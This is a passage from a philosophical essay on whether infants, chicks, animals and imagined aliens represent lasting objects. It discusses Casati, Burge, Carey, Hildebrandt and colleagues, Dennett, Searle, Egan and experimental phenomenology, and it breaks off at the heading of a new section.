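After reading a draft of Casati's paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom told him he had gone too far in suggesting that psychologists can't test such alternatives. Casati replies in a note that even a successful test of Hirsch's proposal would rule out only one rival. There may be countless others, including some that nobody has thought of, and psychologists could never test them all.

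If this justified scepticism about babies' minds, it would equally justify scepticism about most of science. Any set of observations fits countless theories, and researchers don't work through them one at a time. A single result can also eliminate many of them. For example, if the aliens ignore a yellow disc but rejoice at a lemon, that counts against every theory that they respond only to outline and colour.

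Some rivals, however, make the same predictions as the object account in every possible experiment. As Casati says, nobody can test these, but they are the least worrying because their predictions, like those of the Quinean baby's scattered sums, tend to come from the account they are meant to replace. The troublesome rivals explain the evidence in their own terms and differ from the object account only in cases that researchers haven't yet examined.

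As Casati describes Bloom's work, people are biased towards objects in perception, in learning words and in counting, and Bloom thinks the perceptual bias explains the other two. The exceptions, such as flocks, are things whose parts behave in some way that isn't a coincidence, as when birds fly in the same direction. So people may favour a more general category, of which bounded solid bodies are only the most common members. The evidence thus suggested a rival to psychologists' original claim about what people represent.

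Casati later called his position "moderate skepticism". To answer even moderate scepticism, we need a reason to prefer one account of content to another when both fit the behaviour observed so far. Susan Carey and the philosopher Tyler Burge offer different reasons.

### Burge on what fixes content

In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), Burge argues that most mental states that represent something are what they are partly because of their relations to a wider environment. What a creature perceives something as depends mainly on patterns of causal relations between creatures like it and their surroundings, either in its own lifetime or during the evolution of the perceptual system it inherited. On this view, we can't first describe the aliens' state of mind and then ask which things in the world it matches, because generations of interacting with lemons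 helped make it the state it is.

Casati might answer that the aliens have also had generations of dealings with yellow circles. Burge uses biology to narrow down what perception could represent. Animals were eating, mating and finding their way about long before they could perceive anything, in his sense. Biologists explain how they did this by referring to certain kinds of things in their environment, and Burge takes these kinds as the first candidates for what perception represents. He says this tends to exclude "aggregates of undetached rabbit parts", because such things don't feature prominently in explanations of how animals live. The same reasoning would count against the Quinean baby's scattered objects.

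Burge admits that this constraint is very general. It provisionally excludes whole categories, but it doesn't determine what any particular perception represents. He therefore adds that the perceiver must be able to discriminate the thing represented, and that this discrimination must belong to a perceptual constancy. A constancy is a capacity to perceive a property as the same while the stimulation changes. For example, a plate tilted away from you projects an oval onto your eye but still looks round.

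This suggests a better test for the aliens than the yellow disc. A lemon looks circular from one end and oval from the side. If the aliens lose interest when it turns sideways, they may well be responding to circles. If they respond to it as the same shape from every angle and the same size at every distance, it is much more plausible that they see a solid body. On Burge's view, as the philosopher Schwarz summarises it, representing objects requires a suitable causal relation and constancies, but not language or the ability to state what makes something an object. So aliens, babies and bees could all meet the standard.

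Critics of such theories often point out that causal relations alone leave the content open. Light from a lemon comes from the surface facing the viewer, so the aliens are causally related to that surface as well as to the fruit. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* sets out this difficulty for theories that fix content by relations to the environment, and appeals to conscious experience to help resolve it. That may work for human perceivers, but we have no first-person access to an alien's experience. Burge's appeal to biology is more useful here, because the aliens eat the whole lemon, not just its near side.

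It is less clear that biology favours objects over features at places. Biologists could explain how a grazing animal feeds by saying there is grass here and none over there. Gibson was also trying to describe the world that animals live in, and he thought it consisted of substances and surfaces. But other activities depend on particular individuals. A predator that wears down its prey has to stay with the same animal, because switching to a fresh one wastes the effort. Burge's approach therefore seems to support different conclusions about different perceptual systems.

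Schwarz likes Burge's idea that mental states are kinds justified by their role in scientific explanations, but complains that Burge doesn't say exactly what he means. The omission matters in a dispute with Casati. Psychologists explain babies' behaviour by saying that babies represent objects, and Burge takes the success of such explanations as a reason to believe them. Casati suspects that the word "object" comes from the psychologists, and that an explanation without it might succeed equally well.

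### Carey on what infants do with objects

Carey answers this suspicion by looking at what else babies do with the representations that experiments reveal. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), she defends the view that a representation's content depends on both its causal connection with what it represents, as Burge holds, and its role in further reasoning.

Carey thinks babies have object files, which are temporary mental symbols that each stand for one object the baby is attending to. She suspects that these symbols are more like pictures than words. She thinks they represent objects partly because of how the rest of the mind uses them. Babies hold several object files in memory at once and compare one group with another. They can tell whether everything that went into a container has come out, and they can choose the bucket with more cracker in it. They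 can also represent two sets of two objects each. Carey argues that object files are connected with babies' understanding of causes and of people's goals.

This is a good answer to the idea that babies merely respond to objects. The program that labels brown patches produces two numbers and stops. The more another process used those numbers to remember the tables, compare them with other things and predict what would happen if somebody pushed one, the stranger it would be to say that the numbers didn't represent anything.

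Favouring objects is weaker evidence against the idea that babies represent something else, and some of Carey's examples are better than others. To choose the bucket with more cracker, a baby needs only a sense of how much cracker there is, which Strawson's feature-placing speakers could express as "more cracker". Checking that everything has come out of a container is harder to describe that way, at least when the things are alike, because the baby has to match each one that went in with one that came out.

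The philosopher Christopher Hill argues in *Can Carey answer Quine?* (2011) that an argument from pure reasoning defeats Quine's argument about "gavagai", but that Carey's experimental data do not. According to Carey's reply, Hill thinks that nobody could represent a stage of an object, or an undetached part of one, without being able to represent objects. On this view, anyone who credits babies with representing rabbit stages also credits them with representing rabbits.

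Carey answers that Quine credited babies with something simpler, a series of sensory snapshots with associations between them. A baby could have these without representing objects. Carey concedes that one could, in principle, restate any single expectation that babies have as a statistical relation among snapshots, but she rejects this alternative because the object account is the simpler explanation.

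Burge and Carey also disagree about whether babies' representations of objects belong to perception or to thought. In his commentary *Border crossings* (2011), Burge says Carey claims that none of them are perceptual, and he argues that this claim rests on a faulty view of perception. Carey replies that she never denied that there are perceptual representations of objects. Quilty-Dunn argues that perceptual representations of objects are conceptual, and that they develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, a young baby or an animal might represent objects yet fail every test of reasoning about them. The distinction between perception and thought doesn't matter much for naive metaphysics, which covers both.

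### Infants without objects

Carey's concession describes almost exactly what some researchers believe. *Coming from a world without objects* (Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel, 2020) argues that babies up to about one year old have a feature-based ontology. They notice features, the similarities between them and the patterns they form, and they learn how these patterns usually change. On this view, a baby who sees a ball roll past perceives something round, red and moving, but doesn't think of it as the same ball as before or as a different one.

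Hirsch had also mentioned this possibility. Besides the Quinean infant, he described a Humean one, whose world consists of momentary events and the relations between them, and a Strawsonian one, who places features. Hildebrandt and colleagues develop the Strawsonian version into a theory of how children's minds change.

They think representing objects is harder than it seems, because it requires a way of telling when something is the same object as before. Features can't provide this, since any number of balls can be red and round, but position in space and time can, since no two balls can be in the same place at once. So a child needs a system of places that doesn't depend on what the places look like.

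Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that children come to represent objects by learning words such as "this" and "that". A child holding a cup calls it "this", while her father across the room calls it "that". The cup's features don't determine which word is right, and the two swap words if he takes the cup from her. To master these words, the child has to realise that both refer to one item that she and her father are viewing from different positions. If she can learn this only from language, then no animal without language represents objects, and the apes that kept reaching into the box were responding to features.

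The theory needs to explain the experiments that seem to contradict it. On the feature-based reading of the two-screen experiment, the baby has seen many things go behind other things and has learned how patterns in her view usually change. The display with one toy doesn't fit what she has learned, so she looks longer, and this doesn't require her to think about how many toys there are.

Infants' failures are also evidence. Ten-month-olds who see a duck and a ball one at a time do not expect to find both. They also fail when researchers measure reaching instead of looking. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy* (2000), Van de Walle and two colleagues let babies reach into a box after seeing two different things come out of it. After finding only one, 12-month-olds searched longer whether they had seen the things together or one at a time, but 10-month-olds did so only if they had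 seen them together. Van de Walle suggests that the older babies have begun to represent kinds. Hildebrandt and colleagues think the older babies have only learned more about which features change into which, and that a baby with a general notion of an object should not have needed to learn this.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also cite a 2008 experiment by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra. Nine-month-olds watched an adult either reach for an object or point to it while addressing them. The object was then briefly hidden, and when it reappeared, either its position or its appearance had changed. Babies looked longer at a change of position if the adult had reached, and at a change of appearance if she had pointed. The usual explanation is that babies take pointing as a lesson about a kind of thing, so they remember what the object looks like and not where it was. Hildebrandt and colleagues instead propose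 that babies never take anyone to be referring to a particular object, and that pointing and reaching merely draw their attention to different parts of a pattern.

Finally, they appeal to machines. In a 2004 project, researchers trained a robot on the opening part of a well-known infant experiment, in which a cart runs down a track and passes behind a screen. The robot used only image features from its two cameras, which it moved much as babies move their eyes. In 2016, another group built a neural network that predicted the next frame of a video without being given any representation of objects.

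The machines show that a system can behave like a baby in these tasks without its designers building in a notion of an object, but the system may still acquire one in training. A network that learns to predict video, for example, might develop an internal state that tracks one cart through the scene, and researchers could find this out only by looking inside the network.

### Which account is simpler?

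Both sides claim that their account is simpler, but in different senses. Carey means that one principle, that objects last and move along continuous paths, covers many expectations that a feature-based account would have to list separately. Hildebrandt and colleagues mean that their account credits babies with less sophisticated abilities. Neither kind of simplicity settles the matter alone, because a short theory may attribute too much to babies, and one that attributes less may need a very long list of things they have learned.

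Results from babies of different ages favour Carey's view. Four-month-olds pass the two-screen test with toys that look exactly alike, but 10-month-olds fail with a duck and a ball, which look quite different. We would expect the opposite if babies relied on differences in features. The results fit the idea that babies first follow things by place and path and only later learn to use appearance. Carey (1994) argues for this view in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, and holds that babies have the concept "physical object" before they can talk.

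Hildebrandt and colleagues can reply that a gap with nothing in it is also part of a pattern, and that four-month-olds have already learned about such gaps. They may be right, but if a pattern can include where things are, how they move and what failed to appear between two screens, it is hard to think of any behaviour the account could not accommodate. It would then face the objection raised against the Quinean infant, that its predictions are borrowed from the object account.

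Their standard also raises a difficulty. They say that a baby can have an implicit concept of identity if she behaves according to its rules, even if she doesn't represent the rules themselves. A baby who consistently expects one thing to stay one thing would seem to qualify. They have to answer that babies follow the rules only in familiar situations, whereas a child with a real notion of an object could apply it in any situation, whatever features were involved. Researchers can test how far babies' expectations extend by showing them events unlike any they have seen.

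Even adults don't meet a very strict version of the standard. Casati describes an example from the philosopher David Wiggins in which two objects approach each other, meet and separate. They may have bounced off or passed through each other. The visible shapes and paths are the same in both cases, so knowing that the objects are bounded, coherent and continuous isn't enough to work out which is which. Wiggins concludes that we need to know what sort of thing we are following. If so, a baby who can't tell which object is which after two meet may have the same basic notion of an object as adults, and merely know less about the things involved.

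### The same one, out of many

Hildebrandt and colleagues propose two experiments that would be better tests of their theory, because features would be little help in either.

In one task, a child sees several identical toys, and one of them acquires a history. It might come from a different container, fall off the table so that the child and the experimenter have to fetch it, or be given to her as a present. The experimenter then asks her to pick out that toy. Since the toys all look the same, she would normally have to follow that particular toy to succeed. Hildebrandt and colleagues admit that a child who only placed features could in principle pass by following changes across the whole scene. They expect her not to, because the toy's history would draw her attention to the toy and away from the surroundings she would need to watch.

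In the other, the child must briefly put her favourite toy in a container with others exactly like it. She has already learned that the container will be shaken. She can choose a container that is a single open space or one with a barrier that would keep her toy apart from the others. A child who cares which toy she gets back should choose the barrier, while a child who has no notion of the same toy should choose at random, because the toys would be interchangeable to her.

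Passing this second test would be strong evidence that the child has a notion of sameness that goes beyond features, because she would be taking precautions against a mix-up that would make no visible difference. Failing it would be much weaker evidence that she lacks this notion, since she might know that the toy is hers but not foresee what shaking will do, or not mind having a different one.

Animals may care even less which of two identical objects they get. A chimpanzee has no obvious reason to prefer one grape to another just like it, and nobody can explain to it that one is a present. An experimenter could give it a reason to prefer one object by hiding a grape in one of several identical cups when she is about to shuffle them. The chimpanzee would then need to keep track of that cup, and could do so by pulling it aside first. Its first attempt would be the most informative, because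 after losing a few grapes it might simply learn that pulling cups aside brings food.

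## What does it mean to speak as if a non-human mind had an ontology?

Suppose a chick raised with a red ball watches it roll behind one of two screens, then walks round that screen and finds it. A psychologist says, "The chick takes the hidden ball to be a lasting object." She may not be able to rule out that the chick merely takes redness and roundness to be behind the screen. She can then weaken her claim and say only that the chick behaves as if it took the ball to be a lasting object.

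Casati offers this way out but doesn't develop it. He writes that for alien systems we can "go along with an 'as if' construal" of claims about naive metaphysics. Other philosophers have worked out several versions of the idea, mostly while arguing about whether beliefs and mental representations are real. The psychologist's sentence means something different on each version, so different evidence would count against it. The versions also differ on whether she could have a reason to say "lasting object" instead of "cluster of features" when both descriptions lead her to expect the same behaviour.

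### Thirsty lawns

In philosophy, intentionality is the way a thought or a sentence is about something. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), separates intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. A thirsty woman has intrinsic intentionality because she is in a real mental state that is about drinking. The French sentence "J'ai soif" has derived intentionality because it is about thirst only through French speakers' use of it to say that they are thirsty. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that derived intentionality depends on the intrinsic intentionality of minds, which he considers biologically more basic. Somebody who says that her lawn is thirsty knows that it has no desire for water and means only that it is dry and wilting. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and doesn't count it as a kind of intentionality.

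If the psychologist speaks about the chick as people speak about thirsty lawns, she claims only that the chick acts as a creature would if it really took the ball to be a lasting object. She would be wrong if the chick wandered off or searched behind the other screen, but nothing about its mind could prove her wrong. She also has no reason to prefer "lasting object", since it is also true that the chick acts as a creature would if it took redness and roundness to be behind the screen.

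Searle's argument from similar sense organs may well extend to chicks, so he wouldn't assume that a chick is like a lawn, and he could accept the psychologist's original sentence as literally true. Her as-if sentence leaves open whether the original is literally true.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between real content and as-if content. He starts from a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, you can treat it as a player that wants to win and look for its best move, which is far easier than calculating what its circuits will do. We use the same method on people. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck without tracing signals from his eyes to his muscles. For Dennett, if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and with little calculation,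 the system has the beliefs we attribute to it, and there is no further fact about whether they are genuine.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a set of pictures to answer the worry that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, and it changes some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no signals. It is usually shorter to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Ten bits can identify one dot, so a picture with ten wrong dots needs only about a hundred bits on top of the rule. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. When there are so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing,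 there is no longer a pattern.

On this view, the psychologist's sentence is a short description of a lot of behaviour, including where the chick looks, how long it keeps looking and when it stops. She is claiming that the sentence predicts the chick's behaviour well, and with much less effort than a list of movements or a theory of the chick's neurons would take. A few failed predictions don't refute her, because real patterns can be noisy, but her claim is doubtful if she has to invent a new excuse for each one. Dennett's example is someone who insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, because some fantasy had led her to mistake the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so on. A psychologist would be doing the same thing if she said that the chick ignored the ball on Monday because it was expecting a different ball, and on Tuesday because it thought the screen was a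 wall.

The intentional stance can also give us a reason to choose between ontologies if they predict different behaviour. In a note, Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A bird that eats insects follows them one at a time, whereas an anteater treats an ant-infested area as a whole. Dennett suggests that "ant" is a mass term for anteaters, like "water" or "gold". The anteater is then rather like Strawson's feature-placing speakers, and would think "more ant" where the bird would think "another ant". We can say this without knowing anything about either animal's brain.

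Choosing between two descriptions is harder when they make the same predictions. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. A square will be on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, and will stay as it is if exactly two are. Otherwise it will be off. One arrangement of five "on" squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. If we describe the grid square by square, nothing moves, and there is only "on here" and "off there". If we describe it in terms of gliders, a single thing travels across the grid, changing shape as it goes, and another configuration may destroy it. Both descriptions are true of the grid, although the first only places features at locations while the second follows lasting objects. The second is much shorter, but it fails when a stray "on" square gets in the glider's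 way.

Dennett thinks two descriptions of a mind can also be equally good. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each man treats his own theory's failures as noise. Dennett holds there may be no deeper fact about which man has described her real beliefs, and then "The choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer". If this is true of theories that make different predictions, it must also be true of the descriptions "lasting object" and "cluster of features" when they make the same predictions.

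Davidson accepts that we can interpret a person in more than one way, but compares this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because two interpreters, Brown and Jones, may make different predictions about what Ella will do. The comparison fits the chick better, because both descriptions of the chick lead to the same predictions about its behavior.

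The psychologist might still prefer "lasting object" because it is shorter. But a description's length depends partly on the language. English has a short word for a ball and needs a long phrase for redness and roundness that travel together, while a language like that of Strawson's speakers might have a short word for the second and need a long phrase for the first. If she chooses by length, she may be relying on the ontology of English speakers. This wouldn't trouble Dennett, who accepts that creatures with other senses or interests would notice different patterns, but it should trouble anyone who hopes to learn which ontology the chick has.

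### Does the pattern need something behind it?

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them. Dennett replied with a second set of pictures. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced positions, with no sharp edges. He repeatedly picked a small window of three dots at random and made them all the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, much like those in the first set, although no step consisted of drawing a bar. Similarly, "lasting object" might describe a chick's behaviour very neatly even if no single thing in its brain stands for the ball.

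This affects Casati's argument that a mechanism could favour objects without representing them. Dennett can accept the mechanism and still say that the animal represents objects, as long as crediting it with beliefs about them makes its behaviour much easier to predict. That condition excludes the lawn, because calling it thirsty doesn't help us predict anything beyond what we already know from the fact that it wilts without water. The condition may not exclude a heat-seeking missile, whose course is easier to predict if we think of it as chasing an aircraft. People who find it absurd to credit a missile with beliefs will side with Searle.

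Dennett's idea can also be applied to how an animal's own brain represents its surroundings. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* argues that humans learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from sensory input, and that this helps explain where common-sense ontology comes from. A chick might do something similar. If its brain summarised a stream of coloured shapes by keeping track of one ball, the chick would be using the same short description as the psychologist. But this is a claim about how the chick's brain works, so it needs evidence beyond the description's usefulness to us.

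### Telling a story about the chick

Mark Sprevak, in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), asks whether cognitive scientists could talk about representations the way novelists and their readers talk about people who don't exist. Scientists could go on saying that a brain state represents a ball, because this is useful, without believing that it really represents anything. They would then seem to avoid having to explain how brain tissue can be about a ball, and they could keep a successful way of doing science.

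If the psychologist is a fictionalist, her sentence means that the chick takes the ball to be a lasting object in the story scientists tell about chicks. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is correct in a similar sense. She can still make mistakes, because the story has rules. For example, she may be allowed to credit a chick with a belief about a hidden ball only if the chick searches in the right place. But scientists could equally well tell a story in which chicks respond to clusters of features. Even if one story were better, that would not make it a more accurate account of the chick.

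Sprevak raises two objections to fictionalism. The first is that it doesn't avoid the problem of explaining representation. The problem might return because the rules of the story must specify which facts about a chick make it correct to mention the ball and not the screen, which is much like what a theory of representation has to do. The second is that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. A fictional memory of a ball, for example, can't make a real chick walk round a screen.

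Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, defends the broader view that the idea of the mind as an inner world of representations is a useful fiction. Critics say this view undermines itself, because a fictionalist has to say that people imagine this inner world, and imagining is itself a mental state. Toon argues that fictionalists can avoid this difficulty. Someone who is a fictionalist only about chicks' minds doesn't face it, because the people who tell the story can have real minds, but she would have to explain why chicks' minds are fictional and ours aren't.

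A classification of people's attitudes to robots' minds helps distinguish different kinds of "speaking as if". Suppose three people say of a small robot, "It believes this is an apple." An engineer, who thinks robots have no beliefs, means that its object detector has produced the output "apple". A man playing a game with a child means that the robot believes this in the story they have made up. The third speaker has no opinion on whether robots have beliefs, but assumes that this one does in order to predict what it will do, much as a mathematician may assume something for the sake of a proof. If the detector had produced "banana", the engineer's claim would be false, but this wouldn't matter to the man playing the game.

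On this classification, none of the three has attributed a belief to the robot. Attributing a belief to it means believing that it has one, so nobody can do so while taking no position on whether the belief is real. If this is right, the psychologist who retreats to "as if" has replaced her claim about the chick rather than made it more cautiously. The replacement is either a claim about something else, such as the chick's behaviour or brain, or an assumption she finds useful.

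### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2020) treats scientists' talk of content, or what a state represents, as a "gloss" on their theories. She thinks the gloss is not literally part of the theory, but is not make-believe either. Egan separates the physical state that carries a content from the content itself. In an adding machine, for example, two physical states cause a third. We interpret the first two as 2 and 3 and the third as 5, which shows us why the machine is useful, but the first two would still cause the third without our interpretation. Similarly, a computational theory of vision describes what a mechanism computes, how it does so, and which features of the surroundings its states regularly occur with. Egan holds that this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds or fails. Scientists add the gloss, saying that the states represent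 edges, flies or balls, to connect the theory with the ability they wanted to explain.

Egan says that a gloss must be justified, and that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as share prices unless those states followed the market. So the psychologist commits herself to more than Dennett would require. Some state in the chick must correlate with the ball's presence behind the screen and guide the chick's search. If that state turned out to depend only on the screen's brightness, she would have to withdraw her description, even if the chick kept finding the ball.

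Egan also explains how scientists choose between contents that fit equally well. When a fly passes a frog, some state in the frog makes its tongue shoot out. Philosophers have argued about whether this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan answers that this depends on what we want to explain. Someone studying how frogs live in their environment will say "fly", and someone studying how their eyes work may say "small dark moving thing". By the same reasoning, a biologist might say that the chick is looking for its ball, while a vision scientist might say that it is responding to redness and roundness.

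As with Quine's rabbits, the frog's state might also represent a fly stage. Egan thinks scientists say "fly" because they write their theories in ordinary language, which favours flies over fly stages. That reason settles what they should write, but it has nothing to do with frogs. If Egan is right, researchers project their own ontology onto the chick, as Casati feared, when they choose "lasting object" over "series of ball stages". Egan's view also entitles them to do this, as long as they don't mistake the gloss for a discovery about the chick.

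Egan adds that eliminativists, who deny that there are mental representations, are right in a sense, because content no longer appears in a finished scientific explanation. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects that scientists decide in advance to explain things only by their causes, so the absence of content from their explanations is not a discovery. They would leave content out of their explanation of the chick whether or not the chick took the ball to be a lasting object.

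Other critics doubt that this position is stable. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that views like Egan's either misdescribe what scientists do or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* adds that if representation is only a convenient label, scientists lose their main reason for positing it, and that we should conclude that some cognition has no content.

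### The realist's reply

Realists think the psychologist adopted "as if" language too soon. Physicists can't see electrons, but they still say that metals contain them. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, borrows an argument from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who became convinced that electrons were real when he learned that experimenters could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge. Nanay says we have good reason to believe in a mental representation if changes in it directly change behaviour and we can't easily explain the changes in behaviour as a non-representational response to sensory input.

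Sunflower buds turn to follow the sun, but botanists can explain this without representations, so sunflowers fail Nanay's test, while people pass it. In one experiment, researchers used two familiar British brands of matches, one sold in a box 25% larger than the other. When people reached for an enlarged copy of the smaller brand's box, they opened their hands less widely than they did for the real larger box, although the two were the same size. What they knew about the brands had affected their grip. Nanay finds another case even more convincing. You look at a cup and close your eyes, and a friend tells you that she has moved it ten centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly easily, by combining your memory of where it was with what she said. Nanay sees no way to explain this without representations.

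An experimenter can't tell a chick that the ball has moved, but could let it watch the ball go behind a screen and then watch the screen slide across the room with the ball still hidden behind it. If the chick went to the new place without training, it would have combined two pieces of information, and we would suspect that something in its brain was standing in for the ball. But the experimenter would have to rule out that the chick was just following the screen, for example by sliding the screen away from a ball that stayed in a hollow in the floor.

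Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that Nanay's experimenters do nothing comparable to spraying electrons. They change a box or a cup, observe a change in behaviour, and infer that a representation changed in between. Other researchers have acted on the brain itself. In rhesus monkeys, they electrically stimulated neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. But someone who doesn't believe in representations can accept this result and say that the neurons merely help to cause eye movements. To call them representations, we need a theory of what gives a brain state its content. *Neural Representations Unobserved* similarly argues that nobody has yet observed structures in the brain that resemble what they represent, as a map does.

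Drayson allows that representations may exist, but argues that we have to justify believing in them in the usual way, by showing that the theories that posit them are the best we have. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, thinks cognitive science has largely done this. Because representations appear in so many successful explanations, he favours a cautious realism: scientists' descriptions of them are simplified but capture something central about how cognition works.

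Even if the realists are right and the chick really has a representation, the psychologist may still not know whether "lasting object" describes its content. Nanay's argument is about representations that guide actions, and he warns against extending it to beliefs. He also leaves open exactly what these representations represent. His examples are an object's size, shape and position, which a chick could register by placing features.

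### Does speaking as if give up the question?

A psychologist who says only that the chick acts as if its world contained lasting objects may have stopped trying to find out what that world contains. This is true if she is speaking as Searle's gardener does, or telling a story. It isn't obviously true if she agrees with Dennett, who thinks that once we have found the description that best predicts the chick's behaviour, we have found out what it believes.

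Dennett and the realist could disagree about two chicks that behave identically in every possible test but whose brains work differently. The first chick's brain has a single marker for the ball. The marker stays the same when the ball moves or changes colour, and the brain attaches the new place or colour to it. The second chick's brain has no such marker. It keeps separate records of where redness and roundness occur, and has a vast set of rules for updating them. Dennett would say that both chicks believe the same things about the ball. A realist can say that only the first represents a lasting object, and can count what we find in their brains as evidence.

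The realist's answer seems better for the study of naive metaphysics, which asks how a mind divides up the world. The two brains divide it up differently, even though nobody could tell this by watching the chicks. Dennett can reply that if the difference never affects anything a chick does, it is a difference in machinery and not in what the chick believes. But real chicks whose brains worked so differently would probably make different mistakes when they were tired, brain-damaged or in unfamiliar surroundings, and then Dennett too would have a reason to describe them differently.

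A psychologist can provisionally speak as if a chick had an ontology without giving up on finding out whether it has one. Egan notes that scientists often name a state by its content before they know how it works. The vision scientist David Marr, for example, labelled one structure EDGE because of the job it would have to do in his theory. "The chick takes the hidden ball to be a lasting object" can be a placeholder of this kind, as long as the psychologist goes on to look for cases in which a chick that only registered features at places, without representing objects, would behave differently.

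## Would looser standards for phenomenology, or trust in ordinary wording, help?

A psychologist can weaken her claim about a chick by speaking only as if it had an ontology. Casati's other two ways out lower the demands on her evidence. One is to "accept less stringent methodological constraints on phenomenology", and the other is to take the surface form of what people say at face value. Casati gives each less than a sentence and doesn't say which constraints he would relax.

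He objects that introspection is uncontrolled and can misdescribe what people experience. A researcher who wanted to keep using it could respond by accepting weaker controls than a laboratory experiment provides, by recording what people report without deciding whether it is true, or by describing only how an experience is organised rather than what it is like. Researchers and philosophers have already tried all three.

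### Looking at the same drawing

As a student, Casati encountered a weaker kind of control, experimental phenomenology. In Giardino's *Conversazione con Roberto Casati* (2013), he recalls that the Gestalt psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa taught him at a design school in Milan. Kanizsa and his pupil Paolo Bozzi practised this method, which studies how things look by showing people displays and asking what they see as the displays change. Lanfredini (2020), in *The Experimental Phenomenology of Paolo Bozzi*, calls Bozzi the method's most important Italian exponent.

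Kanizsa's best-known drawing consists of three black discs arranged in a triangle, each with a wedge missing on the side that faces inwards. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete discs, with its edges running across the blank paper between them. If you turn the discs so that the missing wedges face outwards, the white triangle disappears.

In *The minimal features of the Experimental Phenomenology of Perception*, Savardi and Bianchi describe the range of arguments the practice allows. At one extreme, one person looking at the drawing is enough to show that the triangle is there to be seen. Other demonstrations take several steps, and some use statistics or the methods of psychophysics, which relates physical stimuli to what people perceive.

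Savardi and Bianchi don't regard this as lax. The Greek verb behind "phenomenology" means to show, and they compare showing a phenomenon with showing somebody the way to a museum. "Turn left" implies "don't turn right", and the visitor can check the directions at each corner until she sees the museum's name. Similarly, anyone who says that the drawing looks like a triangle in front of three discs is denying that it looks like three discs with pieces missing, and anyone else who looks can disagree. The comparison suits the triangle because people can check what happens to it when the drawing changes, though the verb's history doesn't show that the method is sound.

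The practice also puts the burden of proof on those who doubt phenomenology, whereas Casati distrusts it until somebody has controlled it. Sinico, in *On the Foundations of Experimental Phenomenology*, quotes the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who in 1944 asked researchers to respect the obvious characteristics of what they observe and not to reinterpret black as white unless further observations force them to.

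Researchers can trust people's descriptions and still control what those people see. Bianchi and Burro (2022), in *Experimental Phenomenology of Perception*, report Michael Kubovy's view that researchers can rigorously fix the viewing conditions and let participants answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Bozzi also had several people examine a display together and work out a description they could agree on.

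The triangle is useful evidence for naive metaphysics. It looks like a whole object in Casati's sense, since it is in one piece and seems to stand apart from its surroundings, even though the paper is equally white on both sides of much of the triangle's edge. People are misled about the paper but right about how the drawing looks to them, so an illusion can help show what a mind takes the world to contain.

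Agreement among observers is weaker evidence when nobody can vary what they are describing. Most people who tried Schwitzgebel's exercise with the book cover decided they had overestimated how much looked clear to them. If they had discussed the question before trying it, they would probably have agreed on the same overestimate.

### Where perception may deserve more trust

Smith (1995), in *Formal Ontology, Common Sense and Cognitive Science*, holds that, within the limits of their senses, people can tell correctly by unaided perception what is part of what, what is separate from what, and what is moving in relation to what. They do misjudge the paths of projectiles and the steepness of roads. When Bozzi showed people films of pendulums swinging at different rates, they also tended to pick out as natural a swing slower than a real pendulum's. Smith points out that these are mistakes about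 measurements and curves.

Parts and connections make something a whole object. If Smith is right, we could relax our standards for a report of two separate tables and keep them strict for a report of speed or slope. But he is defending the accuracy of perception, not of introspection. A woman can be right that the tables are separate but wrong about how clearly she sees the gap between them.

Casati has himself relied on phenomenology without much control. In 1994 he and Jérôme Dokic argued that sounds are events located in the things that make them, not waves travelling through the air. One of their main premises was that we hear a creak as being where the creaking thing is. Casati treats this as a constraint on theories of sound, and adds that it creates the need for a theory of error to explain cases in which what we hear is misleading. For example, an ambulance's siren seems to change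 pitch as it passes, although the siren itself has not changed. The premise about location rests on how sounds seem to listeners, and a reader can test it by listening.

A chimpanzee can look at Kanizsa's drawing but can't help anyone describe it. An experimenter could reward the chimpanzee for touching triangles and then see whether it touches the blank space between the discs. This might be a good experiment, but she would have to infer from the chimpanzee's behavior how the drawing looks to it, and Casati's doubts about that inference would apply here too.

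Experimental phenomenology depends on who its observers are, even if, as Bozzi held, it is a science of how things are and not of appearances or the process of perception. Smith thinks the common-sense world exists independently of human minds, and he allows that frogs might have their own, governed by different laws. The two would be different ways of dividing up the same reality, as one can slice a cheese at different angles. To learn how frogs divide it, we would need evidence about frogs, and they can't join a group of observers.

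### Recording reports without endorsing them

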